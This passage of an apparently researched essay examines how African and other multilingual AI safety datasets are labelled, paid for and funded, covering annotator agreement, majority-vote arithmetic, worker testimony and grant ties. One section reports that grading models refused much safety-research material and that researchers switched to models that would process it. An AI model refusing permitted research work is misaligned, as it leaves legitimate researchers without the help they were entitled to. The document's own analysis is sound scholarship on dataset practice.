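The same speakers labelled the prompts in English and then judged the translations. They had to place every prompt in one of the ten categories, which did not include "other". Under the guidelines, they were to focus on the user's intent and choose "unsafe" when in doubt. A teenager's request for a funny poem about the ferry people looks innocent in English, so an annotator who followed these rules would probably have labelled it safe.

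The translation check could also have hidden the insult. Reviewers had instructions to look for changes in meaning or intent, and the team corrected the wording where necessary. If translation had turned a harmless question about ferry passengers into the insult, a good reviewer would have had it fixed, leaving no trace of the insult in the dataset.

Finally, the team measured how often annotators agreed. Where agreement was low, it told the annotators and asked them to review their labels carefully, without saying which ones were in dispute. After this review, average agreement was 0.985 on the safe or unsafe label and 0.977 on the category, where 1 is perfect.

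Not identifying the disputed prompts was a sensible precaution, because doing so would have hinted at the answers. But an annotator who learns that her team disagrees too much still has a reason to think about what the others would say. Each language's coordinator also had influence, since they oversaw recruitment, guided and validated the work, and took part in the vote on categories. Azime and colleagues report only the final agreement scores, so readers cannot tell how many labels changed or whether the changes corrected mistakes or removed honest differences.

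The Wolof team had the most doubts about the scenarios, yet it went on to agree unanimously on the labels of nearly 2,000 prompts, including which of ten categories each one belonged in. Perhaps the prompts were so plainly harmless or dangerous that there was little to disagree about. If so, the labels are trustworthy, but the task rarely called for the local judgement that made native speakers valuable.

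### Less exposure to harm, but less choice

Azime and colleagues say they used machine-written prompts partly so that participants would have to deal directly with sensitive content less often. The distress among Kim and colleagues' red-teamers showed that this concern is serious. AfriGuard's annotators also had safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support.

However, the method spared the annotators from writing harmful text much more than from reading it. Half the prompts were harmful by design, so each annotator still read about 1,000 of them in English and then helped check translations.

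Protecting the annotators also didn't require a closed list. An annotator could report a missing harm in one sentence, without writing an abusive poem, because Grok could write the poem. For example, she could say: "People here call us ferry people to say that we should leave." IMDA's online workshops in Singapore had already shown that a team can ask speakers about local harms before the main work begins. A similar meeting with AfriGuard's 30 annotators would have taken little effort and wouldn't have required anyone to write harmful prompts.

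A stronger argument for a fixed list is that it makes the data comparable across ten languages and provides enough examples of each category to train a model. But the team could have kept its ten categories and still let annotators suggest scenarios, with a note for any that didn't fit. The wish to reduce exposure justifies having a model write the prompts, but not leaving the choice of harms to the model and the researchers.

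### Starting from what people wrote

For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive or controversial keywords to search for. These searches found few hateful tweets in some languages, including Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, so the researchers also tried other methods, such as having social media influencers ask their followers to submit words through an anonymous form.

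Such a form, which AfriGuard lacked, would let anyone from the town submit the phrase "ferry people" without being an annotator or having to persuade a researcher that it mattered.

The labels left less room for local knowledge. Annotators marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, then chose the target of each hateful tweet from ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other". These categories would work in almost any country, yet Mustafa and Wu gave AfriHate 2 points for local harm categories. They also gave IndoSafety 2, although five of its six areas come from an earlier list. If they had given both datasets 1, the average for the 27 safety benchmarks would have been 0.74 instead of 0.81.

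A dataset can also include a category of harm but have no examples of it. Mustafa and Wu cite AfriHate as documenting discrimination based on disability, but in eight of its 15 languages the data contains no hateful tweets with that target. Such tweets may have been rare, or nobody may have suggested the keywords that would have found them.

Using real tweets has other drawbacks. Tweets show what people post in public, not what they ask a chatbot in private, and a hate speech dataset doesn't cover fraud or bad medical advice. Muhammad and colleagues also had annotators read real abuse for *AfriHate*, though the annotators could quit at any time.

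Annotators disagreed much more about these tweets than AfriGuard's annotators did about their prompts. Agreement ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The projects measured agreement with different statistics, but a gap this large probably also reflects the material, since real insults are often more ambiguous than prompts a model wrote to be clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

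The word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. AfriHate had only three Hausa annotators, so where they grew up could have decided the label of every tweet that contained the word. Muhammad and colleagues settled the final labels by majority vote but also published each annotator's labels, so later researchers can find the tweets where an annotator who saw an insult was outvoted.

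### Disagreement as information

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) made disagreement among raters part of the training of a guardrail model for Polish. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, mostly through a simple online survey. The texts came from social media and from anonymised prompts that people had sent to Polish language models. Each text received seven or eight ratings on average.

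The model learned the percentage of volunteers who had put a text in each category, so it treated a text that 66% called hateful differently from one that all of them did. Wróbel and colleagues chose not to publish an agreement score, because such scores are based on the assumption that each text has one correct label. They argue that disagreement is informative when slang or context makes a phrase ambiguous.

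To test the model, they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of volunteers had put it there. If 30% of volunteers recognised an insult, the model would be trained on that figure, but the text would count as not hateful in the test.

The volunteers had no more choice of harms than AfriGuard's annotators. They rated texts for hate and aggression, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Wróbel and colleagues left out disinformation, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and copyright violations, because judging these can require context or facts that change and because the project focused on immediate risks. These are good practical reasons, but some volunteers might have cared more about disinformation than vulgarity.

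The results don't yet show that keeping the disagreement made the model better. On 3,000 real Polish prompts, 77.65% of the texts that the smaller Bielik Guard model flagged were harmful, compared with 31.55% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish model of the same size. But annotators checked only texts that at least one model had flagged, so the test couldn't count harms every model missed. They also judged each model by its own categories, and the two models had different training data. Wróbel and colleagues list a direct comparison between percentages and single labels as future work.

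### What a majority vote does to a coded insult

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a project keeps individual labels. Suppose that 30% of the people who might be hired as annotators recognise a coded insult. Anyone who recognises it flags it, and nobody else does. The project picks three annotators at random and uses the majority label, so the insult gets a label if two or three of them recognise it:

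Exactly two: 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189

All three: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Total: 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The majority would flag the insult only 21.6% of the time. If 80% of possible annotators recognised it, the same calculation gives 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896, or 89.6%. The insult could do the same harm to the people it targets in both cases.

| Rule for flagging | 30% recognise it | 80% recognise it |
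|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| At least three of four | 8.4% | 81.9% |
| At least four of seven | 12.6% | 96.7% |
| At least one of three | 65.7% | 99.2% |

Hiring more people from the same pool lowers the chance that a majority flags the lesser-known insult, from 21.6% with three annotators to 12.6% with seven. This happens because a larger group represents the pool more accurately, and most people in the pool don't know the insult. AfriHate required three matching labels out of four in some languages, which under these assumptions would catch the insult only 8.4% of the time.

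Recruiting annotators from a different pool works much better. If a commissioner recruited in and around the town, where perhaps 80% of people know what "ferry people" means, three annotators would usually be enough, but the commissioner would first have to know that the town mattered.

Keeping individual labels also helps, because at least one of three annotators would flag the insult 65.7% of the time, about three times as often as the majority would. But if each annotator wrongly flagged 5% of harmless texts, about 14% of those texts would get at least one flag. A single flag therefore doesn't prove harm, but someone could ask the annotator why she flagged the text.

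Real annotators don't fit these assumptions exactly. Some who know an insult will think it harmless in context, and some who don't know it will guess from the tone. Friends or students from one university are also likely to know the same expressions, so three of them add less than three strangers would. Even so, a majority vote measures how many annotators know an insult, not how much it hurts.

### Motives and pressure

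A finished dataset rarely shows why a harm has no label. The people who chose the labels may never have heard of the harm, or an annotator may have proposed it and been overruled. The funder may have objected, there may have been too few examples, or the money may have run out.

SafetyBench explains that it left out political questions because a test with one correct answer in two languages needs questions on which both audiences agree. That is a valid reason and enough to account for the decision, so it would be unfair to assume outside pressure. But Zhang and colleagues worked in China, where political speech carries risks, so they might also have had other reasons, and outside pressure can't be ruled out from the questions alone.

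The same uncertainty applies when researchers add a category to a list. Azmi and colleagues might have included separatism because they consider it dangerous, because they expect Indonesian users to want the rule, or because leaving it out could have caused trouble for them. A reviewer who sees only the category would give it the same score in each case.

High agreement doesn't show that annotators were free to label as they saw fit, either. Three annotators might give identical labels because the answers are obvious, they share a background, or they want to keep their coordinator happy. A dataset also doesn't record who turned down the job or what those who left early would have written.

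Reviews also miss the datasets that would be most revealing. Mustafa and Wu could score only published benchmarks, which leaves out any safety data that a company keeps private and any project that a funder stops before release. Because pressure can prevent publication entirely, the published datasets look freer than the field as a whole.

A team could help with some of this by publishing the dated drafts of its harm categories, the suggestions it rejected and why, and the labels that annotators changed after being asked to review them. In PLACES, the students' comments under "other" already do part of this by preserving objections that didn't fit the list. But even a complete record would contain only the objections that annotators felt able to raise.

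## Surveys and testimony from annotators

Researchers and journalists have also asked annotators about their work. Annotators have said a lot about unpaid work, low wages and pressure to please clients, but much less about whether any of this changes their labels.

### A survey of people who build language data

In *Building Better* (2024), Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad surveyed people who work on languages with few digital resources. They advertised the survey between June and October 2024 on social media, in online groups and in research communities' chat channels. They received 81 replies from people who worked on more than 70 languages, including Welsh, Setswana and several national forms of Arabic.

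More than 67% of respondents had gone without proper credit at least once, where credit covers both payment for annotation and authorship of the resulting paper. Some had received company merchandise in return for months of work. Some junior researchers had joined projects after hearing that membership was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Others had seen better-known people who contributed little or nothing to a paper take first authorship.

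The 67% is a share of people, and the share of projects that treat people badly could be much lower, especially if respondents had worked on many projects. If one project in five failed to give proper credit, someone who had worked on five unrelated projects would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one bad experience.

People with a grievance also had more reason to reply, and Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias. There may be some bias in the other direction too, because more than 90% of respondents gave their names, and people in a small field may soften criticism of colleagues when they sign it.

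The survey covered language data in general, so a respondent may never have labelled a harmful prompt. It also went out through research networks, where staff of outsourcing firms were unlikely to see it. Of the respondents, 57% had worked only on academic projects and 12% only on industry ones.

Respondents' complaints about existing datasets relate more directly to which harms people record. Some described datasets that followed Western values, or that used only the standard form of a language because well-funded institutions and established researchers held more power. Ousidhoum and colleagues add that some teams, unable to find speakers of a dialect, recruit people from the wider region who don't speak it. Such choices shape a dataset before any annotator sees it. They are evidence of power over the dataset's design, but don't show whether anyone pressed an annotator to change a label.

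### Trust and duty in language communities

Online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk have too few speakers of many languages, so researchers often recruit through language communities, asking friends, colleagues or a volunteer network. Ousidhoum and colleagues point out that personal ties can build trust and make people feel included. An annotator who knows the organiser may also find it easier to say that a question makes no sense, whereas a marketplace worker might worry that complaining would get her work rejected.

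The same ties make it harder for speakers to refuse. Some organisers told them that the benefit to their language should be payment enough, which Ousidhoum and colleagues call emotional manipulation. They found it in projects started by small groups and by large technology companies. The appeal works because many speakers care about their language. In the survey, 60% gave building technology for their own languages as a motive, compared with 38% who wanted to build it for as many languages as possible. Ousidhoum and colleagues connect this with a sense of "duty" towards one's language.

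A sense of duty could affect the labels in more than one way. A speaker who cares how a model treats her language might insist on recording a harm that a hired outsider would let pass. She might also leave out an insult that makes her own community look cruel, or keep quiet about a bad category list because she wants the project to succeed. The survey covered credit and motives, so it can't show which of these is common.

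Ousidhoum and colleagues, who have led large annotation projects, recommend legally binding contracts and an agreement on authorship before work begins. A contract wouldn't remove the sense of duty, but an annotator would at least know how much work she had agreed to do and when she could stop.

### Doing what the client expects

Annotators at commercial firms usually have no personal tie to whoever commissions the work. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

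When the researchers asked what quality meant, staff at both companies and the outside managers described it as doing what the client expects. Annotators took their doubts to a reviewer or team leader, who could pass them up to a quality analyst and finally to the client. Annotators seldom settled questions by discussing them with each other.

A labelling team in Buenos Aires was uneasy when a client left it to choose the categories. The client, a large local company, had given the same trial task to several labelling firms and planned to hire the best. The team had to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and decide how to classify them. Its members wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and they worried about not knowing what the client wanted. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst explained.

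This complicates the expectation that speakers will record more local harms if they can choose the categories. When a contract depends on the result, they may choose the ones they think the client wants. The red-teamers in IMDA's Singapore workshops were competing for points, which may have made it easier for them to propose caste as a category.

A client wanted a company in Sofia to label data for a face-recognition system on mobile phones. The client's instructions listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, which wasn't on the list, though the client may have meant "Caucasian" to include it. The annotator who managed the project was surprised that the researchers found the labels difficult, and recalled that nobody had asked him about them.

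An intern at the company thought clients "would prefer an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". She also said it was hard to explain ideas about race and gender to people with a different first language, and felt the workers showed little curiosity. Any of these could explain why nobody objected to the list.

Judging whether a car door is scratched is very different from judging whether a phrase is an insult. A client that buys image labels usually knows what its product needs, so annotators have some reason to defer to it. A company that buys safety labels in Hausa may employ nobody who reads Hausa. Its annotators may be more confident because they know this, and the company would find it hard to overrule a particular label. But it could still reward agreement, reject a batch or hire someone else next time, and its annotators would then have to guess what it wanted, as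 the petrol station team did.

The interviews also have limits. The founder of the Sofia company proposed the interviewees there, and several spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. Colleagues interpreted for two of them, which may have discouraged complaints. But the managers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they defer to clients. The founder, asked what happened when annotators were unsure of a label, said of the clients, "we usually obey everything that they say".

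### Workers' organisations and the disputes in Kenya

Some workers now publish their own research. For the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and other countries chose their own questions, did research with their colleagues and reported it in essays, films and comics. Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon is titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". A right to opt out is of little use to someone in that position. Alexis Chávez describes how Mechanical Turk pays workers in gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the platform. Mophat Okinyi looks at what happened after Remotasks, another online labour platform, closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. An annotator who knows the platform could close her account has little reason to dispute a guideline.

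Much of the Kenyan testimony is about content moderation, which is a different job from labelling safety data. A moderator decides whether a real person's post may stay on a platform such as Facebook. *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge, 2024) documents the African Content Moderators Union, which workers formed in 2023 after grievances at Sama. Several other Kenyan reports in the inquiry also concern moderators.

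Content moderators' accounts of trauma are relevant to safety annotators because the same firm may do both kinds of work, and both can involve hours of distressing material. Moderators' accounts are a poorer guide to which harms go unrecorded, because moderators apply a platform's rules to existing posts, while red-teamers have to think of the harms themselves.

Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents people who do AI work more directly. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. Labels like his could train a model either to filter such videos or to generate them, and an annotator may never learn which. At the Sofia company, even the man who supervised the labelling of damaged cars didn't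 know what the labels were for.

The most recent dispute concerns Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale (RFI), describes how the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served the company with formal notice in September. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of failing to respect the basic rights of digital workers, including moderators and AI workers.

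According to the report, the company needs speakers of many languages in one place, so it hires foreigners, who often remain in Kenya without legal status. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who leads the Kenyan group Oversight Lab, says the company tells immigration officials its recruits have come for training. She says workers don't complain because they fear the company will use their status against them. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association says workers also face heavy productivity demands, close surveillance and anti-union practices. Teleperformance did not respond to RFI's request for comment. The organisations could sue in France if no mediation begins within three months of the notice.

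If Mutemi is right, a worker hired for her language also depends on her employer for more than her wages because of it, which would give her a strong reason not to argue about a label. But the reported allegations concern recruitment and working conditions, and they don't include a claim that the company made anyone change a label. The lawsuits against Sama, as Koebler describes them, likewise concern low pay and psychological harm.

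Workers in different countries are also starting to organise together. In *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, Dachwitz (2026) reports that more than 100 people joined the first online meeting of Data Workers United in late November 2026. The network plans to offer training and support in labour disputes, and hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. Two established organisations, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Berlin group Superrr, back it, and a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds it.

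Milagros Miceli is a leading figure in several of these sources. She led the interviews in Buenos Aires and Sofia and is head of research at DAIR, which started the Data Workers' Inquiry. The interview study, the inquiry and the new network therefore don't independently confirm one another, although the workers' accounts may still be accurate.

Researchers and reporters also choose whose accounts to publish and what to ask. ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) announced a webinar on this subject, which the Data Labelers Association planned for October 2026. A journalist who asks annotators about trauma will mostly hear about that, so anyone who wants to learn about labels has to ask which cases the guidelines got wrong.

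### Confidentiality agreements

Even when asked, workers may not be free to answer. Dachwitz reports that confidentiality clauses often forbid data workers to talk about their work, and the Data Labelers Association's demands include an end to the harshest of these agreements.

The agreements also restrict researchers. Miceli and colleagues had to sign them before starting fieldwork at the two companies. The client in the car-damage project then asked the researchers not to publish details of its labels and commands, which it considered a strategic advantage. Readers would need those details to judge whether the client had steered the results.

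Much of the testimony is about pay and distress, perhaps partly because a worker can describe her wages or insomnia without quoting a document. To show that a category was missing or a guideline was wrong, she may have to reveal something that belongs to the client. Workers may also care more about wages than about categories.

Commissioners can have good reasons for some secrecy. Safety data may contain personal information or prompts that still get past a model's safeguards, and a test becomes less useful if its questions leak into training data. A narrower confidentiality agreement could protect this material while still letting annotators discuss problems with their work. For example, an annotator could report, without repeating any prompts, that she had no way to label an insult about where people's grandparents came from.

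### What published pay figures show

Reported rates differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Work | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Translation for RTP-LX | $19 to $54 an hour |
| Checking data for SEA-Guard | $18 an hour |
| Red-teaming for Kim and colleagues | $38 a session, or about $15 to $19 an hour |
| Image labelling in Buenos Aires, 2019 | $1.70 an hour |
| Data labelling in Kenya, 2026 | Often a few dollars a day |
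| Annotation for AfriGuard | Above the average daily wage in each country |

A SEA-Guard annotator earned more than ten times as much per hour as a labeller in Buenos Aires had. The figures come from different years and countries, so they don't show a tenfold difference in living standards. The jobs also differed. RTP-LX hired professional translators, and the graduates who worked on SEA-Guard had to pass a test of English and of their understanding of safety text.

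Describing pay only in relative terms can hide how low it is. The $1.70 in Buenos Aires was Argentina's legal minimum at the time and, according to Miceli and colleagues, left workers far below the poverty line. A paper could truthfully report pay "above the minimum wage" for similar work while its annotators lived in poverty. AfriGuard's comparison with average wages is more informative, but a reader would still need the amount and the hours. PLACES reports an average payment per participant, which isn't an hourly rate.

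An hourly rate also doesn't show how much a worker depends on the job. A SEA-Guard annotator reviewed 100 examples per language, which at two minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes and pay $60. Few people would judge dishonestly to protect a job that ends the same afternoon. The labellers in Buenos Aires earned far less per hour, but they received a regular salary with benefits, so they had more to lose. Most of the freelancers interviewed in Sofia were satisfied with their pay, yet many wanted steadier work.

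Higher pay could make an annotator more or less independent. It might allow her to save money and leave a bad project, or make her more anxious to keep a job she couldn't replace. To tell which, researchers would have to report how long the work lasted, what share of her income it provided and whether the commissioner was likely to hire her again.

SEA-Guard's 32 annotators also saw very little of the data. They checked around 3,200 of about seven million training examples (870,000 for each of eight languages), or roughly one in 2,000. They rated about 8% of the examples they checked as low quality, most of them in Burmese.

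Some papers leave out more basic facts than pay. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviewed 54 Arabic datasets against 18 criteria, including whether annotators received financial and emotional support. For five datasets, the review found no information on how annotators were chosen. Annotators' knowledge of dialects matters because 37 of the datasets may mix several. Without this information, readers can't tell whether anyone who understood Algerian Arabic checked an Algerian insult. Nor can they infer from missing pay information whether annotators were underpaid.

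### From dependence to changed labels

Critics who expect sponsors to steer the data need to show that annotators have a reason to please whoever pays them, and that they label differently because of it. The testimony supports the first point well. The closest example of the second comes from Elisabeth, a reviewer at the Buenos Aires company.

On an earlier project, Elisabeth was certain that her team had interpreted the instructions correctly until the client told them they hadn't. She told the researchers that she "had been wrong all along" and that the correction had put the team back on track. She didn't describe hiding her view or giving a label she thought was wrong.

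She may have been right about that. If a client wants pickup trucks counted as cars, that is the correct answer for its dataset. An insult is different, because a client can define a category called "hate" but can't decide whether people in the ferry people's town feel hated. An annotator from the town who had the same experience as Elisabeth might come to believe that the phrase was harmless. If an interviewer later asked whether she had ever suppressed a judgement, she would truthfully say no.

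Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators often accept a client's categories as natural and so don't feel imposed on. This plausibly explains why complaints about labels are rare, but it makes the theory hard to test with interviews. If complaints are taken as evidence of pressure, and contentment as evidence of unnoticed pressure, no answer could count against the theory.

Annotators can also change how they label even when they don't depend on anyone. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 36 people, three for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, to label tweets from a single day. They had to follow detailed guidelines strictly and practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7. Each then labelled 20,000 tweets. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

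Training like this is meant to change people's labels, so a shift between an annotator's first batch and her last could come entirely from the training. The annotators knew they could stop at any time. They also named the target of each hateful tweet in their own words, which left some room for local knowledge. Caste appeared among the targets in the Indian data.

The targets a dataset covers may matter more than its size. Across the 12 languages and countries, the best available models detected hate better where the targets in existing datasets resembled those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the Kenyan data contained only 31 hateful tweets. But if pressure did lead annotators to record familiar targets and skip unfamiliar ones, collecting more labels under the same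 conditions might not correct the omissions.

One credible account from an annotator who knowingly gave a false label to please a client would show that this happens. It would be most convincing with the instruction, the original label and the correction attached. Even a hundred accounts from annotators who chose to come forward wouldn't show how often it happens, because nobody would know how many others had never done this.

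Former annotators could help to answer that question by relabelling some of their own work with no client involved. People are never perfectly consistent, so an annotator might change 20 labels out of 200 by chance, with about ten moving from safe to unsafe and about ten the other way. If 17 became unsafe and three became safe, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Possible causes would include the client's influence and a change in her own views since the project ended. For comparison, annotators who had done the same task without a paying client could relabel their work too. The client would first have to let her see the texts again and allow her to discuss what she changed.

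## Funding records: who pays and who can hold back results

Annotators' accounts show how much they depend on the people who hire them, but seldom where the money comes from. Published papers, grant records and funders' websites often name the source. They show four kinds of tie between companies and datasets: grants, free access to models, company employees as co-authors, and direct contracts for data. Each gives a company a different way to influence which harms are recorded.

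### The backers of AfriGuard and AfriHate

Both datasets received money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for AI training data in low- and middle-income countries. Azime and colleagues also received support for AfriGuard from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Cohere Labs, Cohere's research division, gave them access to its Tiny Aya and Aya Expanse models. One of the 23 authors works at Cohere Labs, and another works at GSMA, which sponsored the African red-teaming contest.

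In AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues thank OpenAI for giving Masakhane credits to use its models. The first author also had support from Google DeepMind. No author lists a large AI developer as an employer.

Neither team says in its acknowledgements how much it received. Both say that their views aren't necessarily those of the fund or its backers, a standard disclaimer that doesn't show whether anyone at the fund read the papers before publication.

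### How the Lacuna Fund chooses projects

The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the German development agency GIZ set up the Lacuna Fund in July 2020, according to *Learning and Evaluation Report* (Chinyamakobvu, Govender and colleagues, 2023). It started with $4 million (Lacuna Fund, 2023), and the Wellcome Trust and other foundations joined later. Google.org is the only backer on the fund's list that belongs to an AI developer, but the list doesn't show how much each backer gave.

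AfriGuard probably came out of Lacuna Fund's 2024 call for language data. The *Request for Proposals* (Lacuna Fund, 2024) lists Google.org as the supporter and gives grantees until October 2026 to publish, the month AfriGuard appeared. The fund put CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, in charge of the call (Lacuna Fund, 2024), and Azime and colleagues mention CENIA in their disclaimer.

The call offered roughly $1 million for about ten projects in Africa and Latin America. Most projects could receive up to $100,000, and a few up to $250,000. Only organisations headquartered in the country or region where they would collect the data could hold a grant. AfriGuard's two lead authors work at a German university, so if this call paid for the dataset, an African partner must have held the grant.

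A panel of experts and data users chose the winners, and its members couldn't apply to the call they judged. Applicants had to explain how they would get informed consent and pay labellers fairly. The panel also looked for local partners who had a say in strategy as well as a role in collecting data. A funder can therefore strengthen annotators' position or weaken it.

The call set no harm categories. It mentioned hate speech, social bias and misinformation among many possible subjects, and asked for datasets that local experts considered necessary. If this was the call that funded AfriGuard, any local harms missing from AfriGuard's ten categories were left out by decisions made after the call.

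Funders had more influence over the fund's strategy than over the choice of winners, in which the rules gave them no formal role. According to Lacuna Fund's *Guiding Principles*, a steering committee of five to nine people sets the strategy, and expert panels advise on the focus of each call. Lacuna Fund's *Steering Committee* lists Gillian Dowie, who works for IDRC, one of the funders. Charitable funds ordinarily give their backers a formal role in strategy.

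The fund's rules also make it hard for a backer to withhold a dataset. Under Lacuna Fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2023), the grantee owns the data and must release it under an open licence, although the panel can allow tighter terms to protect privacy or prevent harm. Lacuna Fund (2025) reports that it had paid for more than 75 datasets by July 2025, of which 44 were available through its website. The others may have been unfinished or hosted elsewhere, so their absence isn't evidence that anyone withheld them. A public list of the missing datasets, with reasons, would show whether any were withheld.

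### Masakhane's funders

Masakhane began as a volunteer network and now has a foundation and a languages hub with several large funders. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months for language models and tools. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* describes $3 million from Google.org for the hub. That money was part of a larger package that also put $25 million into AI for food security, according to allAfrica's *Google Announces $37m Funding in Africa*.

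In January 2026 the hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 African languages. According to TechAfrica News (2026), the backers are Google.org, the Gates Foundation, IDRC and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Later in the year the hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org ran another call for proposals, LINGUA Africa.

Masakhane also helps distribute money. It mentored applicants to the Lacuna Fund's 2024 call, and since July 2025 it has been one of the institutions running the fund. Another is a data science institute at the University of Pretoria that was awarded $1 million by Google. Devex reports that Masakhane has worked with funders on their strategies for African languages.

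These overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, and they give African researchers a say in how donors spend. They also mean that a researcher who falls out with one organisation may encounter it again at the next funder. Two researchers who co-wrote AfriHate work at HausaNLP and Digital Umuganda, and both organisations later won LINGUA Africa awards.

### Grants and the choice of subject

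A grant can influence which harms a project covers before the project exists, because applicants write proposals that funders are likely to accept. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* prioritized areas such as agriculture, education, health, financial inclusion and government services. Suggested cash funding was up to $50,000 for projects that mainly create data and up to $250,000 for projects that apply language technology in one of these sectors.

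The Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications, and 26 won. None of the winning titles on Microsoft's list mentions AI safety or harmful content. Most concern health, farming, education or speech technology. Some of this work may prevent harm indirectly, since a model that understands medical Luganda is less likely to give dangerous advice in that language. But a team that wanted to collect insults like "ferry people" would have had trouble fitting its project into any of these subjects.

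Whether the selection worked against safety projects depends on how many applied. If 10% of the applications had been about safety and the organisers had picked the 26 winners at random, the chance of choosing no safety project would have been about 0.9²⁶, or 6.5%. With 20%, it would have been 0.3%. If nobody had proposed a safety project, the lack of safety winners would not be evidence about the selection either way. The organisers could answer the question by publishing the number of applications on each subject.

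The priorities may not have come from the companies, either. Masakhane names health, education, agriculture, climate and government services as its hub's target areas, nearly the same list as in the call. Masakhane has also worked with funders on their strategies, so it's hard to say who persuaded whom. Many speakers might also choose a health project over a collection of insults if asked.

### Free models and blocked requests

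Free access to a company's models affects what researchers can afford to study. To save money, Azime and colleagues gave paid models one wording of each question and the others five. Cohere's grant made its own models easier to include, and the AfriGuard data then made one of them, Tiny Aya Earth, better at recognising unsafe prompts. This may have helped Cohere, but it isn't evidence that the company influenced the harm categories.

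Companies restricted the research much more visibly through their models' own safeguards. When Azime and colleagues looked for a model to grade replies, some candidates would not process the harmful material:

| Grading model | Blocked or failed, unsafe English prompts | Blocked or failed, unsafe African-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
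| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The team stopped testing Claude because its refusals were costing too much, and used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Similar refusals had already led the team to write the scenarios with Grok 3, and *IndoSafety* had switched to a less capable model for the same reason. A model's refusals can change a study in this way even if its developer has not funded the researchers or spoken to them.

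A company has good reason to block requests for harmful answers, since its filter can't easily tell a safety researcher from someone who would use the answers. It could exempt approved researchers, but they would then rely on an exemption the company could withdraw.

### Company employees as authors

An employee who co-writes a paper can suggest categories or object to a finding, and may need the employer's permission to publish. AfriGuard's published record gives little sign of such influence. The company policies behind its harm categories came from OpenAI and Anthropic, probably because they were public and convenient to adapt. None came from Google, Cohere or GSMA, the organisations that supplied support or authors.

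Azime and colleagues also published poor results for their backers' models. Cohere's Tiny Aya Global did far worse on safety in African languages than in English. Google's guardrail model ShieldGemma 9B scored an F1 of only 53.1% at telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages, and a version three times its size did worse. In AfriHate, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged about 71 at best, compared with 78 for a small model built for African languages.

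These results are evidence that company support does not automatically lead to favourable findings. They are a fairly weak test, though, because a bad score for a small or old model does its maker little harm. Google's more capable Gemini 3.6 Flash came second of ten in AfriGuard's safety scores. A published table also cannot show what anyone may have asked the authors to leave out.

### Direct contracts

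Of the four ties, a contract gives a company the most control, since the company can define the task, correct the work and decide what to release. It is also the only tie for which published records show a developer steering what people recorded. Cohere corrected writers' ideas of what counted as a local harm, and Google used monthly feedback to push the students in PLACES towards local detail.

These cases are public because the companies chose to publish them. A company that told a vendor to drop an embarrassing category would have little reason to report it.

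### Would the data exist without this money?

The best argument for accepting company money is that much of this data would not exist without it. A dataset in 15 languages needs coordinators and paid annotators in several countries, and few universities can cover that from their own budgets. The Lacuna Fund supported more than 75 datasets in five years. LINGUA Africa turned away over 770 applicants, which suggests that more people are willing to do the work than there is money to fund. Refusing Google.org's contribution on principle would leave even more applicants without the money to record harms.

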